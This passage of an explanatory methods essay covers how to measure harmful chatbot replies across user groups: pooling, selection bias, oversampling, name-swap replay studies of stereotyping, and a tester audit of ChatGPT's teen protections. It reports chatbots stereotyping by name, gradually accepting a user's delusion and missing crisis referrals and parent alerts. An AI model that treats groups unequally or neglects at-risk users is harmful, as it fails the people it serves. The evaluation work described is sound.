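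Partial pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average across many languages, because most extreme rates in small groups are partly luck. But Welsh speakers might really receive harmful replies three times as often, perhaps because the developer never tested the model's safeguards in Welsh. Partial pooling would then have hidden a real disparity, and the interval would exclude the true ratio. An exact test on the raw counts would have detected the disparity (p = 0.008). With a hundred times as many conversations, the pooled estimate would be 2.9, so the risk of hiding a real disparity is greatest for the groups with the fewest conversations.

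Analysts should therefore report the raw counts beside the pooled estimates, and shouldn't conclude from a pooled estimate that a small group is safe. They can also give the model information that might explain a high rate, such as how much safety testing each language received. The model then pulls the estimate for Welsh towards those for other poorly tested languages instead of towards the one for English.

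The method needs a fair amount of data, and Kennedy and Gelman doubt that it would achieve much with a sample of 50 people. It also can't make up for variation that the sample lacks, so an analyst can't learn about teenagers from a log without any, however sophisticated the model. The first step also needs population counts that outside analysts seldom have. A census gives the number of 15-year-olds in Wales, but not how many of them use a particular chatbot or how often.

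### Traits that nobody recorded

Both methods assume that people outside the sample resemble the people in it who share the same recorded traits, as Kennedy and Gelman state explicitly. The assumption fails if, among people who share those traits, harmful conversations are more likely than harmless ones to enter the log.

Weighting can't correct that. Harmful and harmless conversations from the same cell have the same recorded traits, so they get the same weight and their ratio doesn't change. If parents forward alarming chats and the log doesn't record who forwarded what, the teenagers' harm rate will be 1.5 times too high in every cell and in any weighted average of the cells. A multilevel regression would have the same error.

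The analyst can still do a sensitivity analysis, like the earlier calculation that the full log's confidence interval would reach 1 if the teenagers' selection ratio were 1.26 times the adults'. Readers may find it easier to judge whether 1.26 is a lot if the analyst translates it into behaviour. Suppose some parents forward their children's alarming chats, which makes a harmful conversation from those homes five times as likely to enter the log as a harmless one. If a share q of teenagers' conversations comes from such homes, and harm is equally common in all homes, the teenagers' selection ratio is 1 + 4q. It reaches 1.26 when q is 6.5%, or about one in fifteen. An analyst who can't rule that out shouldn't claim that teenagers fare worse.

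Selection errors and judging errors multiply. If the judge also catches a 10% larger share of teenagers' harmful conversations than of adults', the interval reaches 1 when the selection ratios differ by a factor of only 1.15. The analysis should also consider errors that make the measured ratio too low. If the teenagers' selection ratio were two-thirds of the adults', a measured ratio of 1.5 would imply a true ratio of 2.25.

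Kireyev did a related calculation in a study that matched near-identical prompts, one refused and one answered by the same model, and compared how often the users continued the conversation. Kireyev calculated how much a hidden difference between the matched conversations would have to change the odds of a refusal to overturn the result, and treats a factor of 3 or more as strong evidence. A fixed threshold would be harder to defend for selection into a log, because a factor of 3 might be implausible for one collection and ordinary for another.

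### Oversampling a small group

A provider that can identify teenagers' accounts can sample them at a higher rate than adults' accounts. In the running example, teenagers have 5% of the conversations. A sample with that mix needs about 973,000 labelled conversations by the more cautious formula, or 760,000 by the usual one. If the provider takes half its sample from teenagers, about 157,000 are enough, with 78,400 from each group.

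If teenagers make up 5% of traffic, the provider needs at least 1.6 million conversations to find those 78,400 from teenagers, though it labels only a tenth of that number. For a group with 1% of traffic, it would need 7.8 million. A large provider has that many, but most public logs don't.

The provider can also avoid most of the loss of precision that repeat users cause by sampling one conversation from each user. Light and heavy users then have equal influence, so the result describes the average user's conversations. To describe the average conversation, the provider would have to weight each sampled conversation by how many its user had, which would give up some of the precision gained.

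An outside analyst can also oversample, by labelling every Thai conversation in WildChat and only a fraction of the English ones. This reduces the labelling work but doesn't correct for the log's unequal selection.

### Why an enriched sample can't give an overall rate

Oversampling leaves each group's harm rate unbiased, but it biases the rate for all users unless the analyst weights the groups back to their true shares. In the running example, the half-and-half sample has a harm rate of 0.125%, midway between the two groups' rates, while the true overall rate is 0.1025%. Weighting corrects this bias but makes the overall estimate less precise. The weights are 0.1 for teenagers and 1.9 for adults, so Kish's design effect is 1.81, and the 157,000 conversations estimate the overall rate about as precisely as a simple random sample of 87,000 would.

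The error can be much larger when researchers oversample the outcome itself. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released ten people's conversations with an AI companion, 27,218 messages in all. They wanted to study moments when the right reply depends on something from an earlier discussion. In a random sample of 1,169 test items, each built on one of the users' messages, only 40 (3.4%) were of this kind. So they added items chosen to include more of them, which raised the share to 10.9% (167 of 1,533).

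Pooling the whole set would give a rate three times too high. Behnam and colleagues calculate the overall rate from the random part alone, and use the added items only to test what AI systems do when the past matters. The resulting rate of 3.4% still describes only ten people, two of whom sent or received 73% of the messages.

An analyst can also oversample for harm, for example by adding every conversation that contains the word "suicide". This finds more harmful replies, but it gives the log a selection ratio above 1. If that ratio differs between groups, perhaps because teenagers use slang for suicide, the comparison will be biased too. The analyst can correct for this by recording each conversation's chance of being drawn and weighting by its inverse. The same correction isn't possible for chats that parents chose to forward, because nobody knows how likely each chat was to be forwarded.

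### Quotas of donors, and privacy

Researchers without access to a provider's traffic can recruit donors by quota, for instance 500 teenagers and 500 adults, though they still can't control who agrees to donate.

The quota should be a number of people, and it has to be larger than the number of conversations suggests. Donors in one of the Clickworker collections averaged 162 conversations each, so 484 donors per group would supply the 78,400 conversations the running example needs. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, however, 162 conversations per person produce a design effect of about 9, which raises the requirement to about 4,400 donors per group and 1.4 million labelled conversations in total. Labelling ten random conversations per donor would cut the labelling to about 227,000 conversations but raise the number of donors to 11,400 per group. Which plan is cheaper depends on the cost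 of recruiting a donor relative to the cost of labelling a conversation.

Since the usual paid panels exclude teenagers, researchers may have to recruit them through their parents. The study will then probably miss teenagers who hide their chats from their parents, and those teenagers may have the conversations that matter most.

Privacy protections further limit what a study can learn about small groups. Behnam and colleagues had every message reworded, with consistent substitutes for names and other identifiers. This preserves what a person meant, but a study of harm would have to check that the new wording hadn't softened or worsened the chatbot's replies.

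Publishers of statistics often withhold small counts, but withholding small counts of harmful conversations can make small groups look worse than they are. If a developer withholds the figure for any group with fewer than ten harmful conversations, a group with 8,000 conversations and a true harm rate of 0.10% will have eight on average, but will reach ten or more by chance about 28% of the time. Its rate would be published only in those cases, and would be at least 0.125%. Requiring a minimum number of users per group instead protects privacy without this bias.

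### Replaying the same messages for different users

In a replay, researchers feed recorded user messages to a model again and label the new replies. If they send each message twice, changing only the information about the user that the model receives, any consistent difference between the replies comes from that change.

OpenAI published the largest early study of this kind, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). ChatGPT can store a user's first name, and the researchers used this to test whether names typical of women and men, or of different ethnic groups, led to different replies. They replayed only the first message of each conversation. Later messages depend on what the chatbot said, so once its first reply changes, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits.

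The messages came from about 11.4 million real prompts, which a language model sorted into 66 tasks such as writing a résumé. The researchers kept up to 20,000 prompts per task. They also kept a separate random sample of 100,000 prompts to measure overall rates, for the same reason Behnam and colleagues kept their random sample apart.

The researchers used GPT-4o to compare pairs of replies to the same message. It classified whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. The researchers didn't label which reply had gone to which name. When they did in early trials, GPT-4o classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, even with the labels swapped.

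Chatbot replies vary at random, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. If a model suggests an education project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name, then in a quarter of pairs the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse will happen. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones, which gives zero in this example. The subtraction also cancels many of the judge's false alarms, since a judge that isn't shown the names should make them equally often in both directions.

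On random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models, but it was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of replies. They also tested some models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred replies, and found biases roughly 3 to 12 times as large.

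For GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates were also about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's stored memories as when it came from a profile the user had filled in. A replay that supplies the trait in an unusual way can therefore mismeasure bias.

Human raters then checked the judge, GPT-4o, on public prompts. The correlation between its ratings and the raters' average was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian with White names, 0.67 for Black with White and 0.34 for Hispanic with White. The study's low reported rates of racial stereotyping are therefore less certain than its results on gender. Another judge, Llama 3.1 405B, reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison, so part of the weakness lay in GPT-4o. The gender check used 50 pairs chosen to span the whole range of ratings, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than among ordinary pairs, nearly all of which are free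 of stereotypes.

### What has followed

OpenAI has since turned the study into a routine test. The *GPT-5.5* system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, describes more than 600 short conversations in which a user gives a name and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." OpenAI chose prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, and it divides the score by ten to estimate the bias in normal use. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.1. The *GPT-5.6* system card, from July 2026, uses the same test, still with GPT-4o as the judge.

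Dividing by ten assumes that these prompts are ten times as hard as ordinary ones for every model. If a newer model has improved more on fairytales than on career advice, or the reverse, the figure would no longer describe normal use. The routine test also compares only male and female names.

Other researchers have extended the method to different traits. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) puts a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before each request, in eight versions that vary age, gender and nationality. Such a sentence can easily state traits that names don't reveal, but few people introduce themselves that way. Behnam and colleagues observed that people tell a companion about their family, health and worries, but almost never state their census category.

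Each language needs its own test, because a good result in English is weak evidence about Spanish. Eloundou and colleagues used English prompts, but *StereoTales* (2026) found that the language of a prompt affects which stereotypes appear in a model's stories.

OpenAI takes a different approach for teenagers, measuring replies against standards written for them. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* introduced OpenAI's first tests dedicated to users under 18, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on them. A score on these tests doesn't show whether teenagers fare better or worse than adults, because a reply that is acceptable for an adult can fail for a 14-year-old.

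### Analysing the replies in pairs

Replay needs less data than a comparison of separate groups, because each message serves as its own control. Suppose a model answers the same messages once for a profile marked as a teenager and once for one marked as an adult, and 0.15% of its replies to the teenager and 0.10% of its replies to the adult are harmful. Many of the harmful replies will be to the same messages. If 0.08% of messages get a harmful reply under both profiles, 0.07% get one only for the teenager and 0.02% only for the adult.

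McNemar's test uses only the messages for which exactly one of the two replies is harmful. If the profile made no difference, either reply would be equally likely to be the harmful one. The analyst needs about 28,000 messages for 80% power, compared with 78,400 conversations per group when the groups are separate. With difficult messages that have harm rates a hundred times as high and the same overlap, about 280 would be enough, though the result would then apply only to messages of that kind.

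OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card applies this test to models that answered the same prompts. The safety score for sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806, which was a significant change. The score for extremism fell slightly more, from 1.000 to 0.943, but that change was not significant, probably because there were fewer extremism prompts.

Replaying a message several times under each profile reduces the effect of the model's randomness, but the repeats don't replace new messages, for the same reason that more conversations from one user don't replace new users.

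### Different treatment and different harm

Replay sends the chatbot the same messages under both profiles, so unequal selection between groups can't create a difference. That is a large advantage for anyone with a convenience log. But replay only shows whether the chatbot treats identical messages differently, and people in different groups don't send identical messages.

Suppose 2% of teenagers' conversations and 1% of adults' are about self-harm, and the chatbot gives a harmful reply in 5% of such conversations, whoever the user is. Teenagers then have a harm rate of 0.10% and adults 0.05%, a rate ratio of 2. A replay would correctly show no difference in how the chatbot treats the two groups, but a developer that relied only on the replay would miss that teenagers get harmful replies at twice the rate.

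With messages from both groups, an analyst can separate the effect of how the chatbot treats each group from the effect of what each group sends. If teenagers' messages get harmful replies 0.15% of the time under a teenage profile and 0.12% under an adult one, the difference in treatment accounts for a factor of 1.25. If adults' messages under an adult profile have a rate of 0.10%, the difference in messages accounts for a factor of 1.2. Multiplying the two gives the overall ratio of 1.5. Unequal selection can distort the factor for messages, which compares two separately selected sets, but not the factor for treatment, which compares replies to the same messages.

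Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing a name misses biases linked to a group's topics and writing style. Replaying first messages also misses harm that builds up over a long conversation, such as when a chatbot gradually comes to accept a delusion.

Some differences in treatment are also acceptable. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) sorts prompts by whether the reply should stay the same when the user's demographic details change, should differ, or may do either. A request to fix a spreadsheet should get the same answer at any age. But a teenager who asks how much alcohol is safe should get a different answer from an adult, and an analyst who counts every difference as harm would penalise the chatbot for protecting the teenager.

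### Testing with simulated teenagers

A replay usually tests the model without the age checks, warning banners and alerts to parents that are part of the product teenagers use. Researchers test those features by opening accounts and pretending to be teenagers.

Common Sense Media, a US group that advocates for children's safety online, did this on a large scale in 2026. On 7 October it published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which describes more than 4,000 prompts. Testers ran a set of these prompts on teenage accounts in July and early August, and ran the same set again after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of extra protections, on 18 August.

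ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but after the launch it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, an account from inside the Institute, reports that some results worsened. Among prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. However, ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often after the launch.

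Testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and the parent received no alert. Four alerts did arrive, all for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Other testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week, with hints that they were teenagers, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teenage version.

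OpenAI rejected the findings. The company said most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). It says linking a parent's account can take several hours and predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks (Fried, *Not safe for kids*, 2026). OpenAI also says its own, larger dataset shows an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18 during the period.

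The timing objection is serious for the alerts and the age checks. A one-week test can't show that a two-week process fails, though it does show that a child can spend a week without the full protections. Fowler replies that the Institute also saw alerts fail well after the first few hours. The objection doesn't obviously apply to the hotline results, which concern what ChatGPT wrote.

OpenAI's point about hotlines doesn't settle that question either. ChatGPT could have displayed hotlines more often because more teenagers were in crisis or because more were using it, so the useful figure would be the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared. ChatGPT might also display a hotline outside the text of its reply, so both sides could be right. Both also have a stake in the issue, since OpenAI sells the product and the Institute campaigns on the issue, although Common Sense Media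 also receives funding from OpenAI.

The fall from 33% to 23% has two further weaknesses as evidence about the teenage version. Detecting a drop of that size with 80% power takes about 315 replies in each period if the samples are separate, or fewer if the researchers pair replies to the same prompt. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.6 in August, so the model might have changed for everybody. Running the same script on adult accounts before and after the launch would have helped to separate the effect of the teenage version from that of the update. It would also have allowed a comparison of teenagers with adults.

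Scripted tests are good for checking whether a safeguard works at all, and anyone with an account can run them. They can't give a harm rate for real users, because the testers decide how often the simulated teenager mentions suicide.

### Matching the method to the question

The best choice depends on what the analyst wants to know and whether they have access to the provider's data.

| Question | Cheapest adequate method | What it leaves unknown |
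|---|---|---|
| Do harm rates differ between groups in this log? | Count harmful conversations in each group, after people review those a judge flags | Whether the log represents other users |
| Does a different mix of countries or languages explain the gap? | Weight both groups to the same mix | The effect of unrecorded traits |
| Which of many small groups may have a high rate? | Multilevel regression, with raw counts beside it | Whether pooling has hidden a real disparity |
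| Could unequal selection explain the gap? | Sensitivity analysis | How unequal the selection really was |
| Do teenagers who use this chatbot get harmful replies more often than adults? | A random sample by the provider, with teenagers oversampled | Whether the cause is what they ask or how the chatbot answers |
| The same, without the provider's help | Donated histories, with a quota for each group | How people who refused to donate differ |
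| Does the chatbot answer the same message differently for different users? | Replay with paired analysis | How much harm each group meets in practice |
| Do the safeguards on teenagers' accounts work? | Simulated accounts, with adult accounts running the same script | How often real teenagers need them |
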